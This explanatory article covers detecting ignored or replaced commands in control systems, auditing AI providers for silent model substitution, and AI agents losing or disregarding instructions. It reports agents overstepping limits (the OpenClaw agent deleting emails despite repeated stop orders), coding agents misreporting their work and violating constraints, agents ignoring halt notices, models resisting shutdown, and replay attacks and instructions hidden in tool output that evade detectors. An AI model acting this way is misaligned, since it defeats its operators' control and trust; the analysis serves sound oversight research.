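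Both methods can miss a failure if the part that sends the signal isn't the part that does the work. If a separate routine resets the watchdog, it can keep doing so after the control program has stalled. It's safer to reset the watchdog only after the program has read its inputs, made its calculations and updated its outputs. A heartbeat should contain a number that changes each time, so that the receiver can detect if a communications device in between is repeating the last message it received.

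A normal heartbeat signal from a controller also doesn't show that the equipment is carrying out commands. The controller can run perfectly while sending commands to a valve whose disc has fallen off.

### Testing commands that are rarely used

If a valve moves every hour and someone checks the result each time, they will find a fault within an hour. An emergency stop may go unused for years and can fail during that time without any sign.

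Designers can make some failures obvious. In a typical emergency stop circuit, current flows all the time and pressing the button interrupts it, so a broken wire stops the machine at once. But the contacts that switch the motor's power can weld together, and then the motor keeps running when someone presses the button. Operators can find a failure like this only by using the command, so they run a proof test, in which they use it at regular intervals to check that it works.

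How often to test depends on how likely the equipment is to fail unnoticed. Suppose dangerous hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, and a test every T hours finds and repairs them all. At time t after a test, the probability that the equipment has already failed is

1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt,

where the approximation holds as long as λt is small. An emergency could come at any moment between tests, so the useful figure is the average over the interval, known as the average probability of failure on demand:

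PFD(avg) ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 57 years, an emergency stop tested every 8,760 hours (a year) would fail to work about 0.9% of the time on average (0.0088). Monthly tests, every 730 hours, reduce this to 0.07%. With yearly tests, the risk rises from near zero just after a test to about 1.8% just before the next one.

The formula assumes that emergencies come at times unrelated to the tests, that repairs take almost no time, and that testing doesn't damage the equipment. It also assumes that failures develop while the equipment is idle. The relief valves at the Babcock & Wilcox plants stuck open in 2% of their uses. If opening a valve causes it to stick, testing more often won't lower that figure.

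The constant rate is a simplification too, since worn equipment may fail more often as it ages and a manufacturing defect like the one at Browns Ferry is present from the start. Such a defect also makes spare equipment less protective, because the spare may share it. With two independent devices, either of which can stop the machine, the average probability that both have failed is about (λT)²/3, or 0.01% with yearly tests. But if only a tenth of failures affect both devices at once, those shared failures alone contribute about 0.09%. Because similar valves might have the same defect, the Tennessee Valley Authority inspected the plant's five similar valves after the Browns Ferry failure and found them intact.

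The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the test exercises the whole chain, from the button or sensor to the physical effect. The NRC describes a backup pump that passed several routine tests but wasn't available when a reactor shut down and needed it. Staff had started the pump by hand in each test, so they never checked whether it would start automatically. Starting it by hand bypassed a protective circuit, which was faulty because someone had left a small valve to its pressure switch in the wrong position.

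NRC's *Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valve Testing and Surveillance* (1989) extended a programme to ensure that motor-driven valves would work under the conditions they were designed for. The Tennessee Valley Authority left the Browns Ferry valve out because it normally stood in the position needed for safety, and later listed that decision among the root causes of the failure to detect the break. Timing the valve's movement might not have revealed the break either. The NRC notes that the engineering code long called for such tests every three months, but a valve with a detached disc can pass if the timing comes from switches on the motor.

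The effect of an incomplete test can be large. If a test finds only a fraction C of the hidden failures, and the rest remain until an overhaul after L hours, then

PFD(avg) ≈ CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2.

With the same failure rate λ, monthly tests that find 80% of failures, combined with an overhaul every ten years, give an average probability of failure on demand of about 1.8%. That is about twice the risk with one complete test a year, even though the equipment is tested 12 times as often.

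A complete test often means stopping production, so operators look for less disruptive ones. They may move a shutdown valve a tenth of the way and back while the plant keeps running. This can reveal a valve that has seized, but not one that would fail to shut tightly. Operators still need to run a full test occasionally, sending the command by the same route as in an emergency and measuring the result. For an emergency stop, that means pressing the actual button and checking that the machine stops.

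## Detecting ignored or replaced commands from a system's behaviour

Complete tests are infrequent, but operators can check commands during normal work by predicting what each one should do and comparing the prediction with measurements. They don't need the equipment's own status messages for this. Discrepancy alarms are a simple version of this check, but a prediction can also cover slower or less direct effects, such as the rise in temperature after someone switches on a heater.

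### Predicting the response

Suppose a pump is delivering 40 litres per minute and the operator orders 41. A flow meter further along the pipe takes one reading per second, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1 litre per minute. The model in this case is trivial, because the flow should equal the order. The residual at reading k is

r_k = predicted flow − measured flow.

The residuals scatter around 0 if the pump carries out the command and around 1 if it ignores it. If the pump responds a minute late, they stay near 1 for that minute and then return to 0. If it slows to 39 instead, they scatter around 2.

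A partly blocked pipe or a flow meter that reads low could produce the same residuals as an ignored order, so the residual doesn't reveal the cause. The method also works only if obeying the order would change the system's behaviour. If the operator orders the pump to stay at 40, the residuals will scatter around 0 even if the pump has lost its connection to the control room.

Most equipment responds gradually, so engineers need a fuller model. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues use a Kalman filter, which predicts the next measurement from past commands and readings and corrects its estimate after each new reading. If the model is right and the system is healthy, the residuals (the differences between predicted and actual measurements) are independent random numbers with a known spread. Errors in the model add to the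 residuals, so a poor model causes false alarms unless engineers set the alarm threshold so high that it misses real failures.

### Adding up small differences

In the pump example, the ordered change is no larger than the noise, so one reading is weak evidence. Many small residuals in the same direction are much stronger evidence. The cumulative-sum test adds them up:

S_k = max(0, S_{k−1} + r_k − κ).

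The sum starts at zero, and an alarm sounds when it rises above a threshold h. The residuals are in units of the noise's standard deviation. Engineers usually set κ to half the shift they want to detect, so κ is 0.5 here. While the pump obeys, subtracting κ lowers the sum by 0.5 per reading on average, but the formula keeps it from falling below zero. After an ignored order, the sum rises by 0.5 per reading on average. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that only a sustained deviation sets off the alarm.

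A typical run after an ignored order might look like this:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 1.4 | −0.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

The alarm sounds at the seventh reading with h = 4 and at the ninth with h = 5, although none of these residuals would be remarkable on its own.

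Engineers choose h by looking at the average run length, which SAS, a maker of statistical software, defines as the expected number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short when something is. These are the standard values for normally distributed noise and κ = 0.5:

| Threshold h | Average readings to a false alarm | Average readings to detect a one-unit shift |
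|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 |

With one reading per second, the lower threshold detects the ignored order two seconds sooner but causes a false alarm about every five and a half minutes, compared with every fifteen and a half minutes for the higher one. Neither rate would be tolerable in a control room. Each further unit added to the threshold h delays detection by about two readings and makes false alarms almost three times rarer. Limiting false alarms to one a day would require an h of about 9.5, and detection would then take about 19 seconds.

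An alarm that tested each reading separately would need a threshold of 2.75 to match the false-alarm rate of h = 4. It would take about 25 readings on average to detect the ignored order, three times as long as the cumulative sum. The cumulative sum loses this advantage when the shift is large. If the flow were wrong by three units, the single-reading alarm would take 1.7 readings on average and the cumulative sum 2.2.

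The formula detects only a flow below the prediction. Engineers add a second sum, with the sign of the residual reversed, to catch a pump that runs too fast. This doubles the number of false alarms.

### When the measurements are a recording

These checks rely on genuine, current measurements. An attacker who controls the sensors' connection can record readings during normal operation, then play them back while sending harmful commands to the equipment. Bruno Sinopoli, an engineer who studied these replay attacks, compared them in CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* to intruders replaying recorded security video.

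The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010. According to Weerakkody and colleagues, it attacked centrifuges in Iranian uranium enrichment plants and relied partly on a replay to hide what it was doing.

A recording of normal operation has the same statistics as live normal data, so the residuals look normal too. There may be a mismatch when the recording starts, but the Kalman filter corrects its estimate after each reading and can soon follow the recording. Liu, Mo and Johansson show in *Active Detection against Replay Attack* that if the filter and the controller together make such mismatches die out, the chance of an alarm during the attack falls to the ordinary false-alarm rate. In other systems the mismatch grows, and an alarm eventually becomes certain.

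A replay is easier to spot when the operator orders something new. If a pump has been running at 41 litres per minute and the operator orders 45, the replayed readings will stay near 41. But a plant in steady operation may go for hours without a large change.

### Adding a secret signal to the commands

Yilin Mo and Sinopoli proposed making small changes all the time. In physical watermarking, the control software adds a small random signal to each command and checks that the measurements reflect it:

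u_k = u*_k + w_k.

Here u*_k is the command the controller would normally send and w_k is the watermark. The watermark averages zero, so it doesn't push the system in one direction over time. Weerakkody and colleagues compare it to a nonce, a random number that one computer sends another to make sure the reply is new.

For the pump, the software could add or subtract half a litre per minute at random every second as a watermark. It would then multiply each watermark value by the measured flow's deviation from 41 litres per minute and average the results. If the pump responds within a second, the average should be about 0.25, which is 0.5 squared. If the flow readings come from a recording, they reflect random choices made earlier, so the average should be about zero.

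With 100 readings and an alarm whenever the average falls below 0.125, this check would raise a false alarm in about 0.6% of cases and miss about 1.3% of recordings. A watermark half as large would need four times as many readings to achieve the same error rates. The check also works without an attacker, because a pump that has stopped responding while still delivering the right flow would show no trace of the watermark.

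With a watermark, the system doesn't run quite as well as it could. Liu and colleagues show that this loss and the average increase in the squared residuals during a replay both grow in direct proportion to the watermark's variance. Weerakkody and colleagues simulated four connected water tanks with watermarks that raised the control cost, a combined measure of errors and control effort, by 10% to 100%. An operator who finds this loss too large can use a weaker watermark and take longer to detect a replay, or use the watermark only part of the time.

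Watermarking also depends on secrecy. Someone who can read the commands can calculate what measurements to expect and forge them. A component that both receives the command and reports the result could do this, since it receives the watermark along with the command. Satchidanandan and Kumar, in *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore have the actuator, the part that acts on the system, add a random signal that the sensor doesn't know. They show that a malicious sensor then can't significantly distort its reports without being detected.

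### Deviations that no test can find

Some wrong behaviour doesn't change the measurements, so no analysis of them can detect it. Suppose two pumps feed one pipe, and the only meter measures their combined flow. The operator orders 20 litres per minute from the first and 21 from the second, but they deliver 19 and 22. The meter still shows the expected 41. Watermarks wouldn't help if each pump still added its watermark to the wrong flow.

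The same can happen in a system that changes over time. Let x′ be the difference between the system's actual state and the state the operator believes it to be in. In a linear system, the difference stays hidden if

x′_{k+1} = A x′_k + B a_k and 0 = C x′_k + D d_k

at every step. Here a_k is the interference with the equipment and d_k the interference with the sensors. The matrices A and B describe how the difference develops, and C and D describe how the difference and the sensor interference affect the measurements. By the first equation, the difference follows the system's own physics. By the second, its effect on the measurements is zero, either because the sensors don't register it or because the attacker cancels it.

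Engineers call such hidden motion zero dynamics. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) that an attack is undetectable if and only if it excites only the zero dynamics. The measurements then exactly match what the system could have produced in normal operation from a different starting state. To show that this can happen in realistic systems, they designed an undetectable theft of water from a reservoir in a standard model of a water network.

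Whether undetectable attacks exist depends on how the system is connected and what its sensors measure. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) showed that checks on a single moment's measurements detect no attacks on the system's dynamics. Following the measurements over time can reveal some of them, and in a system with no zero dynamics every attack is detectable in principle. Real measurements contain noise, so a small deviation may take a long time to detect.

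A separate flow meter on the first pump would expose the wrong flows in the example at once, because it measures that pump's flow alone, which the combined meter cannot do. An attacker would have to forge its readings too, so the extra meter helps most if it has its own connection. Encryption protects the connection but not the measurement. Weerakkody and colleagues note that an attacker can heat a temperature sensor directly, and the sensor will then send a false reading with valid encryption.

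Engineers can also attach an extra system solely for checking. Weerakkody and colleagues added one to their simulated water tanks. Its response to the tanks' state kept changing according to a secret random sequence, and it had two sensors of its own. An attacker who had to guess the sequence was easily detected, but one who knew it could change the water levels and forge every reading without being noticed. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025) also uses auxiliary systems to expose hidden attacks.

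### When a different AI model answers

A company that provides access to AI models can also replace a command. For example, a customer requests a particular model through an API, the interface through which programs send requests, and the provider uses a cheaper one without telling them. The customer receives a plausible answer falsely labelled as coming from the model they requested. This differs from announced routing, in which the provider tells customers that it may choose the model.

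Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models usually named only their family and developer, not their size or version. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often changed even that answer.

Auditors therefore look at behaviour. A model's answers are usually partly random, so nobody can predict a single one, but auditors can learn how often the model gives each kind of answer by sampling a trusted copy. They then use a two-sample test to check whether the provider's answers differ from the trusted copy's by more than chance would explain.

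Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to models' written answers. They asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each, and compared the answers token by token. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test calculates

D = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the provider's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two samples).

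If both samples come from the same model, D should be close to zero. To judge whether a value is too large, the auditor can pool the two samples, split them at random many times and recalculate D for each split. If the original D is larger than 95% of these values, the auditor flags the provider. About 5% of honest providers will also be flagged.

At this sample size, the median detection rate was 77.4% across a range of changes, including quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money) and adding a statistical mark that identifies text as AI-written. The test rarely detected a mild form of quantisation that used 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. A version that compared characters instead of tokens detected every swap between model families, but it detected some swaps within the Llama family only about three quarters of the time.

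Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Quantisation or different settings could also change the answers, so a flagged service had not necessarily switched models. But some answers differed from the original model's as much as those of an entirely different model did.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

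Cai and colleagues looked for ways around these tests. When only a fifth of the answers came from a quantised copy of a large model, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, the test's detection rate stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the quantised copy, much lower than Gao and colleagues had reported. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style distinguished quantised copies from originals no better than guessing.

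Test scores hardly differed either. Llama 3 70B correctly answered 78.2% of the questions in a widely used knowledge test, and its quantised copy answered 77.8%. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

Auditors can test a model better if they have the probabilities it assigned to each token, but many providers don't reveal them. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that uses only the probabilities from the auditor's own copy of the model. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the provider and typically 100 from the copy, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the provider's answer among them. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. The test requires running the model locally, which outsiders can't do with models such as GPT or Claude.

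In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited shadow APIs, services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they send requests. The team found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and examined 24 models offered by three of them. They fingerprinted each model by sending it a fixed set of questions and finding the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven of the 24 matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the advertised model, but poorly.

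Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates of both tests on six services they set up themselves, three of which ran the model they claimed to run. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of cases with no substitution and missed 5% of substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. It missed 18% of the cases in which GLM-4-9B, a small open model, answered in place of GPT-5, although Gao and colleagues had detected every swap between model families in their own trials.

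A matching fingerprint also didn't guarantee the same behaviour. All three shadow services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the advertised model's fingerprint, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not determine why.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper and simpler audit. The auditor asks the model five questions, 50 times each. Each question asks the model to pick at random from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they tend to pick, so the auditor compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted service.

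A chi-squared test, a standard way to compare counts, gives each question a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the models are the same. The audit then combines the five:

T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − p_j)], p = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

The tangent becomes very large as p_j approaches zero, so one revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones. If one question has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have p-values of 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005, well below the usual limit of 0.05.

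Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in all 240 combinations of advertised and actual model. They examined accuracy more closely for four advertised models. With 250 requests, the audit reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four. With 50 requests, it was right 97.8% of the time for DeepSeek Flash and 91.5% for GLM-5.3. A full audit of one of the four cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The 240 combinations did not include quantised copies, which had caused the most trouble in earlier tests.

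The audit often flags the right model when only its settings differ. When the provider asked for answers in a particular format or style, the audit flagged DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. Even small changes, such as a neutral instruction placed before the question, led it to flag Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31% of audits. A customer who asked for specific settings may want to know about such changes, but a flag is not enough to accuse a provider of switching models.

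Repeated audits create false alarms, as repeated flow readings do. A customer who runs an audit every day with a 5% false-alarm rate should expect to flag an honest provider about 18 times a year. It would be sensible to repeat the audit before drawing any conclusion from a flag.

If a provider switches models only some of the time, Miao and colleagues' method can estimate how often. In simulations where half the requests went to another model, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question, and by 3 points with 200. The simulations assumed that this share stayed constant and that the substitute was on the list of known models. The customer can't tell from even an accurate estimate which requests went to the other model.

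*AgentProv* (2026) applies a two-sample test to AI agents' choice of tools. The advertised and actual agents get the same kinds of task, and the test measures the squared distance between how frequently each agent picks each tool. Tool choices are closer to what an agent's operator cares about than answers to simple questions, since two models might answer differently but take the same actions, or answer alike but act differently.

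A provider that recognises the test requests can defeat any of these audits by sending only those requests to the advertised model. Miao and colleagues ask five short questions 50 times each, which would be easy to spot, and they leave this problem to future work. As with a physical watermark, the check is more reliable if the other side can't predict it. Gao and colleagues' method lets customers use prompts from their own work, which are harder to tell apart from ordinary requests but may need more samples to reveal a difference.

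## How AI agents lose, delay or replace instructions

An AI agent may not do what a customer asks even when it runs on the model they paid for. An instruction is only one part of the model's context, the text it reads before it writes each step. The instruction can reach the context late or disappear from it before the model acts.

### Waiting for the model to read a message

A message can't reach a model in the middle of a step, so the harness has to hold it until it next calls the model. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes orders through chat apps such as WhatsApp. OpenClaw's *Command queue*, a page of its documentation, lists four settings for messages that arrive while the agent is working:

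| Setting | What happens to a new message |
|---|---|
| Steer (the default) | The model reads it once the tools now running have finished, before deciding on its next step |
| Followup | It waits until the agent has finished its current run |
| Collect | It waits in the same way, and the harness may combine it with other waiting messages |
| Interrupt | The harness aborts the current run and starts on the new message |

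OpenClaw does not interrupt a running tool call just because a message arrives. Suppose the agent has requested three commands, to run one after another, and the user objects during the first. Under the default setting, OpenClaw lets the first command finish and can skip the other two. If the agent requested that the commands run in parallel, all three finish before the model sees the objection. Some runs can't accept new messages at all, so the message waits until the whole run is over.

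The same instruction can take effect within seconds or only after the agent finishes the job. Unlike a spacecraft command, a chat message has no known maximum duration, so a user who gets no response can't tell whether the model has ignored it or hasn't read it yet.

A long queue can also change what the model reads. By default, OpenClaw holds up to 20 waiting messages per session. If more arrive, it removes the oldest and later gives the model short summaries of them. It can instead drop the oldest messages without a summary, or refuse the newest. If someone sends a long series of corrections, the model might receive only a summary of the first one.

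Chat apps can make a message seem further along than it is. OpenClaw shows a typing indicator as soon as a message joins the queue. A February 2026 release also changed its connection to the messaging service Matrix so that it sends a read receipt when a message arrives, before processing it (OpenClaw, 2026). A read receipt between people suggests that someone has seen the message, but this one shows only that the message has arrived, much like the logical acknowledgement in aviation's text messages.

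A message's effect can also depend on a state the user has forgotten, much like a mode on an airliner. If the agent has a question pending, OpenClaw treats a plain-text message as the answer before it applies any of the four settings.

### Competing with the task, and disappearing from the context

A model can fail to act on an instruction that is in its context. After an hour of work, the context may hold two sentences of instructions and tens of thousands of words of tool output. The task itself can also work against an instruction. "Clean up my inbox" gives the model a reason to delete each old email it finds, while "ask me first" has an effect only if the model applies it before deleting.

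A context also has a maximum size. When a long session approaches it, many harnesses use compaction, in which a model summarizes the older text and the agent continues with the summary instead of the original. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model can no longer read that instruction. The user's chat window still shows it, so the user can't tell from the screen that the agent is working without it.

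### The OpenClaw inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used OpenClaw for weeks on a small test inbox. She came to trust it through small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February 2026 she used it on her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to."

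The agent began deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced her posts on his blog, describes a screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of which included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes.

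Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the mistake as going straight from a small trial to the whole inbox. The trial could not have exposed this fault if the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. The routine tests of the backup pump had the same gap, because staff always started the pump by hand.

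Compaction might explain the deletions, but it doesn't readily explain why three new orders to stop had no effect. Their wording may have mattered. OpenClaw's harness compares each message with a list of stop phrases and ends the run if one matches, without leaving the decision to the model. *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to its code, shows that the feature's earlier tests used single words such as "stop", "abort" and "wait". None of Yue's orders was a single word, so the harness probably handled them as ordinary messages.

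By default, earlier versions of OpenClaw held ordinary messages until the current run ended. If Yue's copy did this, the model could not have read her orders while it was deleting her emails. If her copy passed them on during the run, the model read them and kept deleting. Her posts don't show which happened, and the two would look the same to someone watching from a phone.

Within about two days, OpenClaw released a version that recognised "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and the exact words "do not do that". The release notes don't mention Yue, but the match with her messages is probably not a coincidence. A stop phrase still has to be the whole message. Looser matching would recognise "stop, those are the wrong emails", but it would also end the run when a user asked for a hotel near a bus stop.

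Almost all the public evidence comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots, and accounts differ on the damage. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. Yue was not certain of the cause. She had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's configuration files, but thought she might have missed one.

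The agent later wrote to Yue that it had violated her instruction, but that message is poor evidence that the instruction was still in its context during the deletions. A model generates each reply from what its context contains at that moment, and by then the context included her complaints.

According to Windows Central, the agent also promised to get explicit approval in future and said it had saved this as a hard rule. A saved rule can outlast a chat message if the harness puts it back into the context after each compaction, but the model may still not follow it. Giving the agent permission to read emails but not delete them would have enforced Yue's instruction even if it was no longer in the model's context.

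### Rewritten prompts and rerouted requests

Software can also change a request before it reaches the model that will carry it out. Image services often use a language model to expand short prompts, because image models tend to produce better pictures from detailed descriptions. OpenAI's DALL·E 3, released in 2023, rewrote prompts this way, and its API returned the rewritten prompt with the picture. A developer who asked for "a dog" could see that the image model had been asked for, say, a golden retriever in a sunny park.

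If a service shows users the image but not the rewritten prompt, they can't tell whether an unwanted detail came from the rewriting or from the image model, so they don't know whether a more precise prompt would help.

Chat services can replace the model that receives an instruction as well as the instruction's wording. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it said a router would choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each message. Users could see when the slower model was in use. The following month, OpenAI began sending some emotionally sensitive messages to a different model, even in conversations where the user had selected the older GPT-4o. ChatGPT did not indicate the switch in the conversation, but OpenAI said it would name the active model if a user asked.

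That leaves users to suspect a change themselves, and they can't reliably tell which model answered a single message from either the model's description of itself or a statistical test.

Agents can also switch models. OpenClaw lets an operator list fallback models to use when the preferred one is unavailable. The operator has agreed to the switch in advance, but needs a record of which model handled each step to know when it happened.

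A more worrying replacement can occur when a user approves a command. Many harnesses show the user a command and ask for permission to run it. Before the February release, OpenClaw could in some cases display only part of the command, so even a careful user could approve harmless text while the rest ran unseen. The release ties the approval text to the complete command and rejects certain requests in which the two don't match.

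### What developers objected to in 20,574 sessions

The largest body of evidence on how often agents depart from instructions comes from programming. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects whose developers had made their logs public. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026 and involve agents such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code.

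The team used a language model to find episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or intended, and the developer then corrected it or objected. A second pass discarded almost half of the candidates because the conversation did not support them, which left 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% of the sample genuine. An episode could fall into several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

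| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| It misdiagnosed the state of the project | 11.56% |
| It went beyond the request | 10.20% |
| It ran malformed commands | 2.87% |

Many of the constraint violations in the study were commands that agents ignored. For example, developers told agents to mark a task as done only after approval, but the agents marked it done without approval, sometimes after repeated objections. Misreading a request is closer to replacing it. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate numbered pages, and the agent built a page that loads more content as the user scrolls. Agents also treated a question about the code as permission to change it. The study has no category for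 delayed instructions.

These percentages cover only the failures developers complained about, not everything the agents did wrong. Suppose agents violate 100 constraints and make 100 false reports. If developers catch 90 of the violations but only 50 of the false reports, violations will appear almost twice as common in the data. A false report that the developer believes never enters the data, so the true share of misreported work is probably higher than 22.58%.

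Tang and colleagues expect developers to object to violated constraints more reliably than to small coding errors, which a developer may fix without comment. So the 38.33% may be too high as a share of all failures, even though the count of violations is probably too low. The developers also chose to publish their logs, and their habits may differ from those of programmers inside companies.

The analysis attributed 73.68% of the constraint violations to a failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received. It attributed only 4.30% of all episodes to lost context, as in Yue's account. This evidence suggests that agents disregard instructions far more often than they lose them. But failure to follow a clear instruction was the residual category for causes, and a chat log may not show what a compaction removed, so that category could include some lost instructions. In another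 26.85% of episodes, the log did not show the cause.

In a smaller group of violations, agents followed their usual practice instead of the developer's stated preference. One agent refused to use an available language model, apparently because the agent's knowledge was out of date. Others added checks to scripts that the developer had asked them to keep minimal. These substitutions can be hard to spot because the result often looks like good work.

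Violated constraints made up 49.49% of episodes with command-line agents, compared with 32.26% for agents built into a code editor. But command-line agents produced fewer episodes per user message (0.051, compared with 0.132). Multiplying these figures gives roughly 2.5 violated constraints per 100 messages at the command line and 4.3 in an editor. Neither comparison shows which setting makes agents follow instructions more reliably, because each command-line message may set off much more work and the two groups used different agents for different tasks.

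Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per message fell. Violated constraints and misreported work made up a larger share of the remaining episodes, and coding mistakes a smaller one. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward passing tests more than following a developer's rules, which is harder to measure.

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Most of those 11 involved an agent crossing an explicit limit on its authority, such as publishing a release without confirmation. Damage stayed low partly because people were watching. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself without a prompt in only 2.99% and after the developer objected in 91.49%.

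### Telling a running agent to stop

An order to stop is a simple test of whether an agent obeys, because stopping takes no skill. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, ran such a test with a standard notice that a server can send to an AI agent. The notice tells the agent to issue no further commands, report what it has done and return control to its operator. It resembles robots.txt, the file websites use to ask search engines to stay away from certain pages.

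The agents had to check a server's health by looking at its disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, and then write a summary. They chose their own commands. After the first or second command, Munirathinam delivered the halt notice either as a message in the conversation or at the end of the output from the agent's latest command. An agent counted as stopping only if it ran no more commands.

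The first two models tested, OpenAI's older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, did not stop in any of the 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the health check. When the notice came as a message, the agents acknowledged it in all 20 trials, but they tended to do so only after finishing the work and writing the summary. When the notice came in the command output, they never mentioned it.

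The acknowledgements showed only that the halt had reached the model. The silence in the other 20 trials is harder to judge. Attackers can hide instructions in web pages and files, so developers have good reason to train models not to obey text in tool output. An agent that ignores a halt notice there may be following a sensible rule, though it could still tell its operator about it.

Munirathinam then repeated the test with the notice in the command output. GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none of 20 trials, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 and mentioned the notice in 19. With so few trials, the true stopping rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94% for Gemini and as high as 17% for GPT-4o-mini. Even so, the two ranges are far apart.

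Another experiment tested six models from four companies with simulated tools. In one set of trials, the agents decided how to respond to the notice. In the other, the harness scanned every tool result for the notice and ended the loop as soon as it appeared, so the model never got another turn.

| Task | Model | Where the notice appeared | Stopped | Mentioned the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server check | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
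| Server check | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Server check, repeated | GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Server check, repeated | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Simulated tools | Six models, free to continue | Tool output | 28 of 120 | – |
| Simulated tools | Six models, harness ends the loop | Tool output | 120 of 120 | – |

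The result of 120 out of 120 follows from the harness's design. Once the harness detects the notice, it doesn't call the model again, so the model's willingness to stop makes no difference. The trials show that the program worked with six real models and never stopped a run by mistake in 60 trials without a notice, all of which contained only harmless tool output. In real use, an attacker who could place the same notice in a web page might be able to halt any agent that read it.

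Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28 voluntary stops, and the other five models stopped in only eight of their 100 trials. The newest of the five, Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in at most five of 20. This is some evidence that the problem persisted after GPT-4o, but Munirathinam's results don't cover the stronger models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released since. An operator would normally send a halt in the conversation, but the trials of that method cover only the two oldest models.

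The task may also have made stopping seem unimportant, since a health check that only reads information does no harm if it finishes. A model might respond differently if its next command would delete something, but Yue's experience is a reason not to count on that. Other researchers have found that some models actively resist being shut down when it would keep them from finishing a task.

A model's behaviour before a task begins does not reliably predict what it will do partway through. Munirathinam also tested a notice prohibiting automated access, shown when an agent first connected to the server. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini in 11. Yet GPT-4o-mini never stopped once it was working, while Gemini was more likely to stop midway than to withdraw at the start.

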